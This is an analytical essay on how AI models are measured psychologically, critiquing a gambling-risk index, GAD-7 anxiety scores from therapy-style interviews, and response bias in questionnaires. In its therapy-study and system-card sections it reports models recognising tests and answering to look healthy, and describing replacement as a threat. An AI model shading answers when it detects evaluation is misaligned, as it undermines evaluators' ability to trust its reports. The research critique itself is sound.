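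The best bet size depends on the odds as much as on the target. Ekhad and Zeilberger consider a player who wins 60% of even-money bets and wants to turn $100 into $200. Bold play, which here means betting everything at once, succeeds 60% of the time, but betting about a tenth of one's money each round succeeds more than 99.9% of the time. The index would score an all-in bet 0.70 both here, where it is a very bad choice, and on the slot machine, where it would be the best one.

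This defence of large bets can fail when stakes are capped, as Schweinsberg proved for some even-money games, but the $100 maximum makes no difference to a $200 target because bold play never stakes more than about $67. A moving target is a bigger problem because the 1965 theorem assumes a fixed one, so it doesn't justify the large bets of a model that keeps raising its target. Chen and colleagues study a debtor whose debt grows with every bet, and at the slot machine's payout, bold play is no longer optimal if the debt grows by half or more each time.

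More importantly, the defence applies only when reaching the target is worth the risk. The debtor will be killed at dawn unless he repays in full, so any smaller sum is worthless to him, but a model that quits keeps its $100. Half of the prompts set no target, and models went bankrupt under those too. The base prompt asked for rational decisions, which most naturally means trying to end with as much money as possible on average. By that standard, the model should quit without betting.

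If irrationality means giving up expected money, the index measures it poorly. The expected loss depends only on the total staked, so one $100 bet loses as much on average as ten $10 bets. But the $100 bet scores 0.70 on the index, while a run of $10 bets scores about 0.04 if the balance stays near $100. The total staked is a better measure, and Lee and colleagues had already reported it. On that measure, Claude did far worse than Gemini.

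The index best tracks the risk of going broke quickly. That risk is worth knowing about in a system that handles money, but calling it "irrationality" is misleading.

### Loss chasing in dollars and in proportions

In the 2025 results, chasing wins was more common than chasing losses. Averaged over the four models, the share of bets that were larger than the previous one rose from 14.5% after a single win to 22.0% after five wins in a row. After losing streaks, it stayed between 7% and 10%. The models also kept playing more often after wins (81% to 89%) than after losses (76% to 80%). Lee and colleagues named both kinds of chasing as core features of gambling addiction, but the index has a component for chasing losses and none for chasing wins.

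The 2026 version measures chasing by the bet-to-balance ratio instead of the dollar amount, and by that measure the increase is larger after losses. The new definition could produce this reversal without any change in how the models play.

A player that starts with $100 and always stakes 20% of its balance first bets $20. After a win it has $140 and bets $28, and after a loss it has $80 and bets $16. This player chases every win and no losses if bets are measured in dollars, but chases neither if they are measured as a ratio of its balance. With a fixed $10 stake, the ratio moves in the direction of loss chasing, rising from 10% to 11.1% after a first loss and falling to 8.3% after a first win.

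A player who loses $40 out of $70 and then stakes the remaining $30 looks desperate, but the dollar measure records a smaller bet. The ratio measure catches this case, but it also registers a player who repeats the same small bet while losing, because the bet becomes a larger share of the balance. Lee's team allow for this when they analyse the models' internal states by first removing whatever can be predicted from the balance and the round number.

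The set of models changed too, so the two versions can't show whether any particular model switched from chasing wins to chasing losses.

### Do the separate indicators rise together?

By 2026 Lee and colleagues had stopped summing the three indicators, but their new results are still relevant to whether the indicators reflect one property.

The best behavioural evidence for a single property is that measures of risk-taking rise together in all four commercial models as prompts gain more modules. A general disposition to take risks could produce this pattern, but so could several unrelated habits that the same prompts encourage. For example, a prompt that sets a profit goal gives a model reason both to bet more and to keep playing. The 2026 paper leans toward the second explanation. It reports that some models raise their bets after wins while others persist whatever happens, and it describes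 chasing as a broad category in which "several strategic biases converge on similar risky outcomes".

The results for the two open-weight models, Gemma-2-9B and LLaMA-3.1-8B, are less consistent with the index measuring a single property. These models played the slot machine, the investment task and a third game called the mystery wheel, in which the model decides whether to spin.

| Game | Model | Loss chasing | Aggressiveness | Extreme betting |
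|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machine | Gemma | 0.307 | 0.173 | 0.029 |
| Slot machine | LLaMA | 0.166 | 0.225 | 0.135 |
| Investment | Gemma | 0.323 | 0.211 | 0.095 |
| Investment | LLaMA | 0.296 | 0.343 | 0.364 |
| Mystery wheel | Gemma | 0.404 | 0.095 | 0.002 |
| Mystery wheel | LLaMA | 0.345 | 0.285 | 0.175 |

In all three games, Gemma chased losses more than LLaMA, while LLaMA bet more aggressively and made more extreme bets. Which model is the more pathological gambler therefore depends on the measure used. The games' ranking also depends on the measure, since both models chased losses more on the wheel than in the investment task but bet smaller shares of their money on the wheel.

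Adding the columns into a single total would hide this. With the 2025 weights, Gemma would score 0.17 on the slot-machine task and LLaMA 0.18, although LLaMA went bankrupt more than ten times as often. The comparison is rough because the 2025 weights were meant for the older definition of loss chasing.

### Looking for the property inside the model

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden would require a state of the model that causes the scores, not just correlations between behaviours. Researchers can look for such a state directly in an open-weight model.

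Lee and colleagues trained regressions to predict each indicator from Gemma's and LLaMA's internal activity just before a decision. For Gemma on the slot machine, the regressions explained about 17% of the variation in aggressiveness, 6% in loss chasing and 5% in extreme betting. On the mystery wheel, loss chasing was easier to predict than aggressiveness.

The team found that one common way of removing the effect of the balance leaks information from the test data. In one case, the leak inflated the explained variation from 29% to 78%, and the team reports figures without it throughout. The readouts of post-loss increases also worked on prompts left out of training, and readouts failed when the team shuffled the labels. For Gemma's slot-machine play, the record of the game alone explained 14.0% of the variation, and adding internal features raised this to 20.5%. The internal state therefore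 contains some information about the next bet that the balance and the history don't, which could be useful for monitoring.

It is much less clear that the information is the same from one game to the next. The features that best predicted loss chasing on the slot machine predicted it worse than a random baseline on the mystery wheel, and the reverse test also failed. For aggressiveness, Gemma's 200 most predictive features overlapped by 56% to 68% between any two games, and LLaMA's by only 6% to 14%. Both ranges are far above chance, but in LLaMA even a single indicator seems to depend on mostly different features in each game.

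The researchers also compared the model's internal states before bankruptcies with those before voluntary stops. In each game, the difference between the two gives a direction in the model's internal space. Some of these directions also helped distinguish the two outcomes in other games, even though the directions for different games were almost at right angles, which normally suggests that they have little in common. A readout from Gemma's slot-machine games, applied to the mystery wheel, ranked a bankrupt game above a voluntarily ended one 92% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In LLaMA, a readout from the investment task did so only 45% to 47% of the time on the slot machine.

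Part of this shared component may just reflect the balance, since a game that ends in bankruptcy ends with little money. When the team removed the balance from the internal states, the shared component in LLaMA still did better than random directions, though only barely in the investment task (0.655 against 0.649). In Gemma, it did worse than random directions in all three games. The team also point out that a voluntary stop can follow either cautious play or a lucky run, so the comparison is coarse.

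### Pushing the model toward larger bets

Interventions provide the best evidence that something is shared. Betting dropped when the team removed a direction built from a model's own bets, and adding that direction in Gemma raised betting more than adding random directions did. Gemma's directions for aggressive betting in the three games also point partly the same way, with cosines between 0.43 and 0.67 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones).

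Lee and colleagues then tested whether such directions transfer. Before the runs, they made ten main predictions about how pushing Gemma along a given direction would change its behaviour in a given game. Seven came true, one short of the pass mark they had set. All three misses were on the mystery wheel, where Gemma already spun 82% of the time, leaving little room for an increase. In LLaMA, the investment and mystery-wheel directions had the opposite of the expected effect in their own games.

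Seven correct predictions out of ten is a respectable result, and to their credit, the team reported that it fell short. But some of the correct predictions are evidence against the index measuring a single property. Pushing Gemma along its slot-machine betting direction made it stake more on the slot machine but choose risky investments less often. Pushing it along the direction for risky investments had the opposite effects. The team had predicted these results from the angles between the directions. A general appetite for risk should have raised both the stakes and the number of risky choices.

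The model might still have a general appetite for risk if it trades one risk for another, staking more when it picks safer options. But then neither the size of its bets nor its choice of investments would measure that appetite on its own, and a score based mostly on the share of money staked would be an especially poor measure.

This internal evidence comes entirely from Gemma and LLaMA, which were not among the four models in the 2025 comparison of index scores. For those four, the evidence that the index measures one property is still its correlation with bankruptcy.

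## How role and question format change a model's symptom scores

Premise 4 requires a score to reflect the model rather than the prompt or answer format. The slot-machine results depended heavily on the prompt, and symptom scores could depend on it more, because a model can change how it describes itself without changing what it does. The most thorough test of this premise is in the July 2026 version of *When AI Takes the Couch*, the study in which ChatGPT scored both 12 and 0 for anxiety.

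### Chatbots as therapy clients

For the therapy sessions, Khadangi and colleagues used questions written for therapists. The researcher playing the therapist promised to keep the model "safe, supported and heard" and asked follow-up questions about whatever it brought up, but never suggested that its training had been painful. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok still told similar life stories, in which early training was a chaotic childhood, later correction was punishment, and replacement by a newer model was a lasting threat. Claude repeatedly declined the role of client, saying that it had no feelings.

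The models then answered 22 questionnaires on subjects including attention deficit, anxiety, autism, compulsions, mania, dissociation, shame and postnatal depression. The researchers reworded items that didn't fit a chatbot and tried to preserve what each item measured, but they report no test of whether they succeeded.

A later experiment used the GAD-7's standard wording. The models had to say how often over the last two weeks they had been so restless that it was hard to sit still, although each session was a new conversation with no memory of earlier ones. A literal answer would be 0 or a refusal, but the model refused every item in only one of 100 sessions.

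### One question at a time or all at once

This table gives the GAD-7 scores from the original set of questionnaires, which the models answered in the client role.

| Model and mode | One item per turn | All seven items together |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Extended Thinking | 12 | 0 |
| ChatGPT, Standard | 7 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Expert | 7 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Fast Beta | 7 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 15 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.0 Fast | 7 | 16 |

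The question format changes how models rank as well as their scores. ChatGPT's Extended mode scores as more anxious than Gemini Fast when the items come one at a time, and much less anxious when they come together. Its score on a worry questionnaire fell from 80, the highest possible, to 16, the lowest. The researchers give a single score for each setting, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

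They attribute the lower scores to the models recognizing the test. When ChatGPT and Grok saw a whole questionnaire, they often identified it and then gave answers near the healthy end of the scale. This resembles social desirability bias, people's tendency to answer surveys in ways that make them look good. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha et al., 2024) reports the same bias in every model tested, in experiments that varied how many personality questions a model received. GPT-4's answers shifted by 1.20 human standard deviations, a very large effect.

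Newer models also show this bias. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) gave nine models invented personas with known personality profiles. The models' answers on ordinary rating scales were strongly skewed toward what is socially desirable. The bias shrank when the models had to choose between two statements that were about equally flattering, and their answers still largely matched the assigned personas. This format would be hard to use in a symptom screen, because a choice between two symptoms shows which one is worse but not whether either is severe.

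Gemini often recognised the test too, but its scores rose when it saw the whole questionnaire, so social desirability doesn't explain them. A good answer may depend on the role, since a therapy client is supposed to have problems. The persona experiment makes this plausible because it shows that a questionnaire can measure a character researchers assigned.

Format also matters for less sensitive questions. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questions about the habits of language models, such as refusing harmless requests, and asked 25 models each question 30 times. The answers were very consistent from run to run, but how the models ranked on direct statements was unrelated to how they ranked on scenarios with four options, with an average correlation of −0.07. A model's consistent answers in one format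 can therefore fail to predict its level of the same trait in another.

### Four styles of interview

Khadangi and colleagues followed up with four controlled experiments, totalling 525 sessions with five versions of the three chatbots. Only one experiment, with 100 sessions, used the GAD-7. Each session began with the same 13 open questions, such as what the model feared about the future, followed by the seven GAD-7 items one at a time.

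The interviewer had one of four styles. The warm interviewer was supportive and reassuring. The cognitive-therapy interviewer asked the model to find a negative belief in each of its answers and restate it in a more balanced way. The neutral interviewer was restrained. The boundary interviewer told the model that if presenting itself as having feelings would be misleading, it should say so.

The researchers also counted recurring themes in the open answers. They classified some as emotional, such as shame or fear of replacement, and others as technical, such as training or constraints.

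| Interview style | Average GAD-7 | Moderate or severe | Emotional themes per answer | Technical themes per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 13.1 | 80% | 1.78 | 1.99 |
| Cognitive therapy | 14.0 | 96% | 2.39 | 2.07 |
| Neutral | 0.04 | 0% | 0.40 | 2.54 |
| Boundary | 0.00 | 0% | 0.27 | 2.74 |

The reported averages and effect sizes imply that interview style accounts for 85% to 90% of the variation in GAD-7 scores, so differences between the models can explain little of it. The share would have been lower if the four styles had been more alike. The 25 neutral sessions produced a total of one point, so Gemini, which had scored high in the earlier tests, scored at most one point across its five neutral sessions.

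Test recognition can't explain the gap between styles, because when the researchers asked afterwards, the models named the GAD-7 in all 100 sessions. It could still explain the earlier difference between formats. A model that sees all seven items at once can identify the test before answering any, but one that sees them one at a time may not identify it until it has given several high answers. Testing both formats under each interview style would help settle whether it does.

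Khadangi and colleagues attribute the gap to the interviewer's "relational stance", but their prompts also assigned different roles. The warm and cognitive-therapy prompts told the model it was the client. The neutral prompt called it a respondent, while the boundary prompt used neither label and asked it to avoid diagnostic language. The high scores therefore appeared only when the model had the client's role, and warmth may have had little to do with them. Another of the experiments varied role and warmth separately, though it counted themes instead of using the GAD-7. The therapy role clearly increased the number of themes, while warmth had little effect, if any, and may have slightly reduced it.

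The text that preceded the GAD-7 differed too. In a warm session, the model had already written 13 answers full of fear and shame before it reached the first item, and such text can raise an anxiety score by itself. In *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias* (2023), GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 wrote passages about things that made them feel anxious. The researchers placed these passages before the items of another anxiety questionnaire, and models' scores rose. A model may simply be choosing ratings that fit what it has already written.

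A person's anxiety also changes with circumstances, and a questionnaire about current feelings should reflect that. But the GAD-7 covers the past two weeks, so if a patient scored 0 with a reserved interviewer and 13 with a kind one, a clinician would doubt at least one of the scores.

### A stable pattern or an adopted role

Khadangi and colleagues think the models have a stable way of describing themselves, but do not argue that the anxiety score itself is stable. The self-descriptions centre on training, constraint, evaluation and having to be useful to have any worth. On this view, the interview style determines whether a model expresses these themes in emotional or technical language. The researchers call the pattern an "alignment conflict schema" and do not claim that the models are conscious or suffer.

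The models may instead be playing a role. Their training data contain many therapy transcripts, memoirs and writings about AI, which a model playing a troubled chatbot could combine into a convincing story.

Several results support the researchers' explanation. When every question came in a fresh conversation, the models produced 96% as many themes as in continuous sessions, so the themes do not depend on a long conversation. Telling a model that its history involved no shame or punishment did not noticeably reduce them. When the researchers banned words such as "training" and "alignment", explicit mentions of training fell from 17.1% of answers to 1.1%, but paraphrases remained common. The themes also appeared in a performance review with no therapist or client.

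These results are stronger evidence against the idea that a story builds up over a conversation than against role-playing, because each fresh conversation repeated the role instructions. The researchers also cite the fact that first answers contained an average of 2.33 themes in both continuous and fresh conversations. But the two conditions were identical for the first question, so any theory would predict the same result.

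The questions may also have prompted the themes. The performance review asked what failures the model worried about and how it handled pressure, so a relevant answer would naturally mention evaluation and limits. The researchers counted evaluation pressure as a theme, and the therapy question that drew the most themes was "How do you relate to the people who evaluate or rely on you?"

The technical content persisted most reliably. When the models had to refer to themselves in the third person and avoid emotional language, shame disappeared from all 175 answers, but 60% still explicitly mentioned training. Chatbots do undergo training and evaluation and do have constraints, so a model that mentions these facts in several settings may be describing itself accurately, without any inner conflict.

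The evidence that the pattern differs between models is also modest. The three families' theme profiles had similarity scores of 0.95 to 0.97, where 1 means identical proportions. Gemini's responses mentioned shame more often and Grok's mentioned evaluation more often, but a much larger difference was that Claude refused to take on the role at all.

The results suggest that the GAD-7 scores mostly reflect the role and the surrounding conversation, while some of the technical themes may come from the models themselves. Those themes are not anxiety symptoms, and they were most frequent in the two interview styles where the anxiety scores were near zero.

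Khadangi and colleagues suggest that the schema might contribute to excessive caution or flattery, but they did not test this. Contreras's results are a reason to be sceptical. When 151 people rated samples of the models' writing, their ratings had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the models' self-descriptions. For caution, the trait that people rated most reliably, the correlation was −0.14. Even if a model describes itself the same way every time, the description may not match its behaviour.

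### The Alignment Trauma Motif Index

Khadangi and colleagues counted the themes with a composite they built, the Alignment Trauma Motif Index. Each answer gets one point for each of 11 themes it contains, and the index is the session total. In their methods section, they call it the Alignment *Themed* Motif Index, which is the better name because an answer that calmly says the model learned from a dataset gets the same point as one that confesses shame.

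The index adds together themes that do not behave like signs of one property. In a factor analysis of ten of the themes, explicit talk of training and expressions of shame loaded in opposite directions on one factor, at 0.75 and −0.42.

The same analysis limits how high the index's internal consistency could be. Its largest eigenvalue, which measures how much variation the strongest single dimension captures, was 1.84. For ten items, the average correlation *r* can't exceed

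(1.84 − 1) / 9 = 0.093,

so Cronbach's alpha can't exceed 0.51 for a single answer. Totals over a whole session could be more repeatable because they combine many answers, but that would not make the themes more alike.

The total index can hide differences in what sessions contain. In the third-person experiment, sessions had nearly the same average index as ordinary therapy sessions even though they contained no shame, because technical themes made up the difference. The index also changed less than the GAD-7 score between the warm and neutral interviews. The average index was about a quarter lower in the neutral interviews, at 38.4 compared with 50.6, while the average GAD-7 score fell from 13.1 to almost zero. Some of the fall in the index may reflect length, since the neutral prompt asked for shorter answers.

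The index is also hard to defend as a composite, because the researchers give no reason for weighting all 11 themes equally and no evidence that the total predicts anything. Their separate counts of emotional and technical themes are more informative, since the emotional count at least rises and falls with the GAD-7. They hid the interview conditions from whoever coded the answers, and they linked every point to a quotation so that other researchers can check the coding.

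### Clinical assessments in system cards

In April 2026, Anthropic included a psychiatrist's assessment in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document that describes its tests of the model. The psychiatrist interviewed an early version of the model for about 20 hours, using a psychodynamic approach, which looks for unconscious patterns and emotional conflicts. The card gives no score on a human screening questionnaire, but it describes the model in clinical language, as having a "relatively healthy neurotic organization", with exaggerated worry and a compulsion to perform and earn its worth.

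Khadangi and colleagues found similar themes in other companies' models. Either these concerns are common to many models, or therapy tends to draw them out of any model that agrees to take part. The psychiatrist also found Claude "hyper-attuned to the therapist's every word", which is a good reason for a second assessment by someone with different expectations.

Fukui (2026), another psychiatrist, points out in a reply, *Whose Psychiatry Was Summoned?*, that the psychodynamic approach is only one of several. A clinician working from diagnostic criteria might describe the compulsion to perform as perfectionism with sensitivity to rejection, while a cognitive therapist might see a belief that worth depends on competence. These descriptions have different implications. Fukui does not say that the assessment was wrong, but notes that clinicians who interpret a human patient's account have ways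 of cross-checking it that are missing here.

Anthropic's psychiatrist also devised a more standardised test, with 75 control prompts and 400 prompts meant to provoke psychological defences such as denial. Another Claude model scored the replies and found a defence in 2% of them, compared with 15% for Claude Opus 4. Every model got the same prompts, which makes the comparison fairer than one based on interviews. The decline could still reflect a change in writing style, and the card does not report that human clinicians checked the scoring.

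Anthropic's system cards for two later models have no section by a psychiatrist and rely partly on interviews about the model's circumstances. The *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) describes the model as "unusually skeptical of its own self-reports". The *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports an average self-rating of 4.41 on a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral. The rating differed by 0.69 points depending on whether interviewers led the model in a positive or negative direction.

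The 0.69 figure is more than twice the gap between the highest and lowest average ratings of the four Claude models compared in the September card (4.66 and 4.38), so small differences between models are hard to interpret. It is still small on a seven-point scale, and Anthropic calls the model robust to leading interviewers. More broadly, Anthropic acknowledges in the card that the welfare results may reflect "any combination of model character, tone, evaluation awareness, and welfare".

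Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, seems to be increasing. In automated behaviour tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic's reviewing system linked this awareness to a specific choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

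## Response bias in questionnaires and choice tasks

A model can give the same score on every run for reasons unrelated to the questions' content. If it tends to pick high numbers on any rating scale, it will look anxious on an anxiety questionnaire every time. Psychologists call this tendency response bias. Keeping the prompt fixed avoids the effects of role and question format, but not response bias, which would be present under every prompt.

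### Forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items

Test designers guard against response bias by writing some items so that agreement indicates less of the trait. On a neuroticism scale, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. A neurotic person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, while someone who habitually agrees accepts both. The scorer flips the answers to reverse-keyed items before totaling the scale, so the habit of agreeing cancels out if there are equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items.

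Some anxiety questionnaires include statements that describe feeling calm. For example, the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory, which *Machine Learning Based Anxiety Detection in Older Adults using Wristband Sensors* (2021) used with 41 people, includes "I feel calm" and "I feel relaxed".

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, use keying to estimate how much of the variation in scores is bias. They write a respondent's answer to an item as

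*x* = *m* + *k*(*θ* − *m*) + *b* + *ε*.

Here *m* is the midpoint of the scale, *θ* is the respondent's trait level, *b* is the respondent's bias, and *ε* is noise. The keying *k* is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reverse item, so reversing an item flips the sign of the trait term but not the bias term. On a five-point scale, a respondent with a trait of 4 and no bias averages 4 on forward items and 2 on reverse items. A respondent with a trait of 3 and a bias of 1 averages 4 on both.

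Over many items the noise averages out, which leaves

forward mean = *θ* + *b*,

reverse mean = 2*m* − *θ* + *b*.

A higher trait level raises the forward mean and lowers the reverse mean, while a higher bias raises both. Across a group of respondents, the covariance of the two means is therefore

Cov(forward, reverse) = Var(*b*) − Var(*θ*).

The correlation *ρ* between the two means is negative if respondents differ more in the trait than in bias, and positive if they differ more in bias. If trait and bias are also uncorrelated, the share of the variation due to bias is (1 + *ρ*)/2.

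### Fifty-six models and 20,993 people

Meyer and colleagues gave 56 language models a personality questionnaire with 300 items, each in a fresh conversation, and compared them with 20,993 people who had answered the same items. The questionnaire's keying is nearly balanced; its neuroticism scale, for example, has 33 forward-keyed and 27 reverse-keyed items.

For neuroticism, the correlation between mean answers to forward and reverse items was −0.82 in people and +0.68 in models. The other four traits showed the same contrast. Bias accounted for 9% to 16% of the variation between people and 81% to 90% of the variation between models. Five models gave the same number for every item, but excluding them only lowered the models' correlations to between +0.55 and +0.74. Trouble with negation doesn't explain the result either, since dropping the reverse items that contained a negation hardly changed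 the correlations.

These percentages describe differences between models, so they don't mean that 81% to 90% of any single answer is bias. If training had made all 56 models about equally calm, even small biases would account for most of the differences. The estimated trait levels do cluster near the midpoint of each scale. But a model that ignores which way the items are worded also scores near the midpoint, so the clustering may only show that some models weren't responding to the items' content.

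Among the 46 open-weight models (1 to 70 billion parameters), larger models were slightly less biased, but the correlation was not statistically significant for any trait. Even so, when personality scores change with model size, part of the change may occur because larger models read the items more accurately. Schelb, Borin and colleagues (2025) found in *R.U.Psycho?* that agreeableness and conscientiousness scores rose with size in one family of models. If the smallest models ignored whether an item was worded for or against a trait, their scores would have been near the midpoint whatever their personality.

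The ten commercial models were less biased. Their typical bias matched the median person's for agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was about twice as large for openness and extraversion. Meyer and colleagues conclude that even these models fall outside the human range, but they compare the models with the average of thousands of people, whose opposite biases partly cancel out. The models look better when compared with individual people, though noise in each person's answers makes people look more biased than they are. Ten models are too few for firm conclusions, and Meyer and colleagues treat this part of the study as descriptive. The case against personality scores is therefore strongest for small open-weight models and much less settled for the commercial chatbots in the therapy study.

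Not all differences between models are bias. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) asked ten open-weight models to rate more than 100,000 words on qualities such as emotional intensity and morality. After separating out each model's general tendency to rate high or low, they found that 16.9% of the variation came from particular models' reactions to particular words. A model's unusual ratings on one quality also helped predict its unusual ratings on others. This is good evidence that models have stable individual patterns, but they leave open whether the patterns predict anything else a model does.

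### Yes, no and the first option

In Meyer's study, some models were biased toward high answers and others toward low ones. A general habit of agreeing with the user would have biased them all in the same direction.

In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) instead concluded that models answering in English are biased toward "no", whether "no" means agreeing or disagreeing. Braun asked five models thousands of questions about legal texts in several wordings, including "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" These two work like a forward and a reverse item. A model that responds only to the content says "yes" to exactly one of them, so its two "yes" rates should average 50%. The table gives these rates, calculated from Braun's English counts.

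| Model | Yes to "Do you agree?" | Yes to "Do you disagree?" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 59% | 63% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 42% | 78% | 60% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 75% | 53% | 64% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38% | 92% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 49% |

On this measure, four of the models lean toward "yes" and GPT-4o has almost no bias. Braun got the opposite result by comparing the number of "no" answers to the "disagree" question with the number of times the model chose "void" over "valid". But a "no" to that question means the clause is valid, so Braun should have compared it with "valid". The choice between "valid" and "void" isn't a neutral baseline either, because the option corresponding to "yes" always came first.

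The direction of response bias probably depends on the model. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that on yes-or-no questions, some models lean strongly toward yes and others strongly toward no, including current models that reason before answering. A researcher therefore can't correct for it by subtracting the same amount from every model's score.

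### High reliability without a trait

Meyer and colleagues also gave the models 24 scales and tasks on risk-taking, for a total of 29 instruments. Some had only forward items, and others were fully balanced between forward and reverse items. The more balanced an instrument was, the less its items varied together in models, with a correlation of −0.95 across instruments, compared with −0.41 in people. On instruments with few or no reverse items, the models' answers had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.85 to 0.96, which researchers would normally take as a sign of a good scale. On balanced instruments, alpha fell to around zero or below, reaching −0.52 on one choice task.

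The response model predicts this pattern. After reverse items are flipped, two items with the same keying have a covariance of Var(*θ*) + Var(*b*), and two with opposite keying have Var(*θ*) − Var(*b*). Bias therefore makes every pair of items look more consistent on a scale with only forward items, while its effects nearly cancel on a balanced scale. A balanced ten-item scale has 20 pairs with the same keying and 25 with opposite keying, so if respondents differ only in bias, the average correlation is slightly below zero and alpha is negative.

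Keying also affects the score. A model with a neuroticism of 3 and a bias of 0.5 scores 3.5 on the forward items alone and 2.5 on the reverse items alone. A researcher could therefore make the same model look neurotic or calm by choosing which items to use. When Meyer and colleagues compared forward-only and reverse-only profiles on 14 instruments, the average absolute bias was 0.48 for open-weight models, 0.23 for commercial ones and 0.09 for the average person.

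Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023) had earlier reached a more optimistic conclusion about reliability in *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-3.5 a personality questionnaire under 2,500 combinations of instructions, wordings, languages, answer labels and answer orders. Its scores varied less across these settings than scores vary across people, and they concluded that its reliability was satisfactory. But one person's scores over 2,500 tests would also vary less than scores vary across people. Although GPT-3.5's scores were fairly stable, a consistent response bias can also produce stable scores.

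### Anxiety and gambling screens that point one way

All seven GAD-7 items, which *Metareasoning constraints couple narratives, affect and cognition* (2025) reprints, describe a problem: feeling nervous, being unable to stop worrying, worrying too much, having trouble relaxing, being restless, being easily annoyed and feeling afraid. A higher answer always means more anxiety. The nine PGSI items and the 20 scored SOGS items are also all scored in one direction.

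With only forward-keyed items, the response model reduces to *x* = *θ* + *b* + *ε*, so only the sum of trait and bias can be estimated from the answers. Suppose an AI model's average answer on the GAD-7 is 1.7, for a total of about 12. Each row of this table would produce that score. The last column shows the expected answer, on the same 0 to 3 scale, to an additional reverse-keyed item such as "I feel calm".

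| Trait | Bias | GAD-7 total | Total without the bias | Expected answer to "I feel calm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 0 | 11.9 | 11.9 (moderate) | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | +1.2 | 11.9 | 3.5 (below mild) | 3, the maximum |
| 2.3 | −0.6 | 11.9 | 16.1 (severe) | 0.1 |

The GAD-7 can't distinguish between these three models, but a few reverse-keyed items could. For the model in the second row, the formula gives 3.7 for the extra item, which is above the scale's maximum. This is a weakness of the response model, which doesn't limit scores to the scale's range.

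A high Cronbach's alpha on the GAD-7 wouldn't show whether models' answers reflect anxiety or response bias, because either one can make all the items correlate. A group of models would match the human alpha of 0.92 if differences in anxiety accounted for 62% of the variation in each item, or if differences in bias accounted for 62% and anxiety for none.

A model that ignored the content of the questions could get a clinical label. If it answered "several days" to every GAD-7 item, it would score 7, which counts as mild anxiety. In the therapy study by Khadangi and colleagues, four of the six chatbot versions scored exactly 7 when the items came one at a time. The totals alone can't show whether those versions gave the same answer to all seven items. On the PGSI, a model that answered "sometimes" to all nine items would score 9 and count as a problem gambler.

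Screens whose items are all scored in the same direction are less of a problem in people than in AI agents. In Meyer's study, response bias explained a much smaller share of the differences between people, at least for personality, and clinicians have checked GAD-7 scores against interviews.

Meyer and colleagues did not test the GAD-7. Their risk battery included a gambling questionnaire, for which they gave the models real people's earlier answers and measured how likely the models were to give each possible next answer. This doesn't show how a model would answer the questionnaire on its own.

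Shuffling the answer options addresses only some response biases. *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias* tested 12 models on a 21-item anxiety questionnaire in all 24 orders of its four answers, and again with reworded questions. Six models scored consistently enough to stay in the study. This check can catch a preference for the first option, but a model that prefers the word "often" wherever it appears would pass. Meyer and colleagues likewise found that reversing the answer scale for every item did not remove the link between keying and reliability.

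Reverse-keyed items in a balanced questionnaire can show that an AI model is responding to the content of the questions, but not whether it is describing itself or a character. An AI model playing an anxious therapy client would agree that it worries and deny that it feels calm, so the statistical response model would attribute its answers to anxiety.

### The same problem in choice tasks

Choice tasks are also subject to response bias, because a model may favour an option for its label or its place in the list. The equivalent of reverse keying is to make option A the risky one in some problems and option B in others, which helps distinguish a tendency to choose risky options from a tendency to choose a particular letter.

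Meyer and colleagues found that bias averaged 0.51 on the risk instruments and 0.30 on the personality scales. Their evidence from choice tasks is harder to interpret because, in one of the two tasks in the profile comparison, the risky option's position changed together with whether the gamble involved gains or losses. People often take different risks with gains and losses, so some of the apparent bias in that task could be a real difference in preference.

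In the investment task of Lee and colleagues, the order of the menu depended on the type of model.

| Option | Open-weight models (LLaMA and Gemma) | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Highest-variance gamble | Take the money and stop |
| 2 | Middle gamble | Lowest-variance gamble |
| 3 | Lowest-variance gamble | Middle gamble |
| 4 | Take the money and stop | Highest-variance gamble |

Lee and colleagues renumbered the choices afterwards so that each number meant the same thing for all six models. Renumbering makes the results readable, but it can't undo any effect the order had on the choices. A tendency to choose the first option would make LLaMA look reckless and GPT-4o-mini look cautious. Even a weak tendency could matter, because all three gambles in the open-weight version lose 10% of the stake on average, so expected value gives no reason to prefer one to another.

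The order therefore makes comparisons between the open-weight and commercial models unreliable, including their rates of bankruptcy and of choosing the riskiest gamble. It also affects averages over all six models. Goal prompts raised bankruptcy much more in the commercial models than in the open-weight ones, but some of that gap could come from the menus. Comparisons of the same model with and without a goal prompt are much more reliable because the menu was the same both times. A constant preference for one position would mostly cancel out, unless it left the model almost no room to change. Gemma, for instance, chose the riskiest gamble less than 1% of the time with or without a goal.

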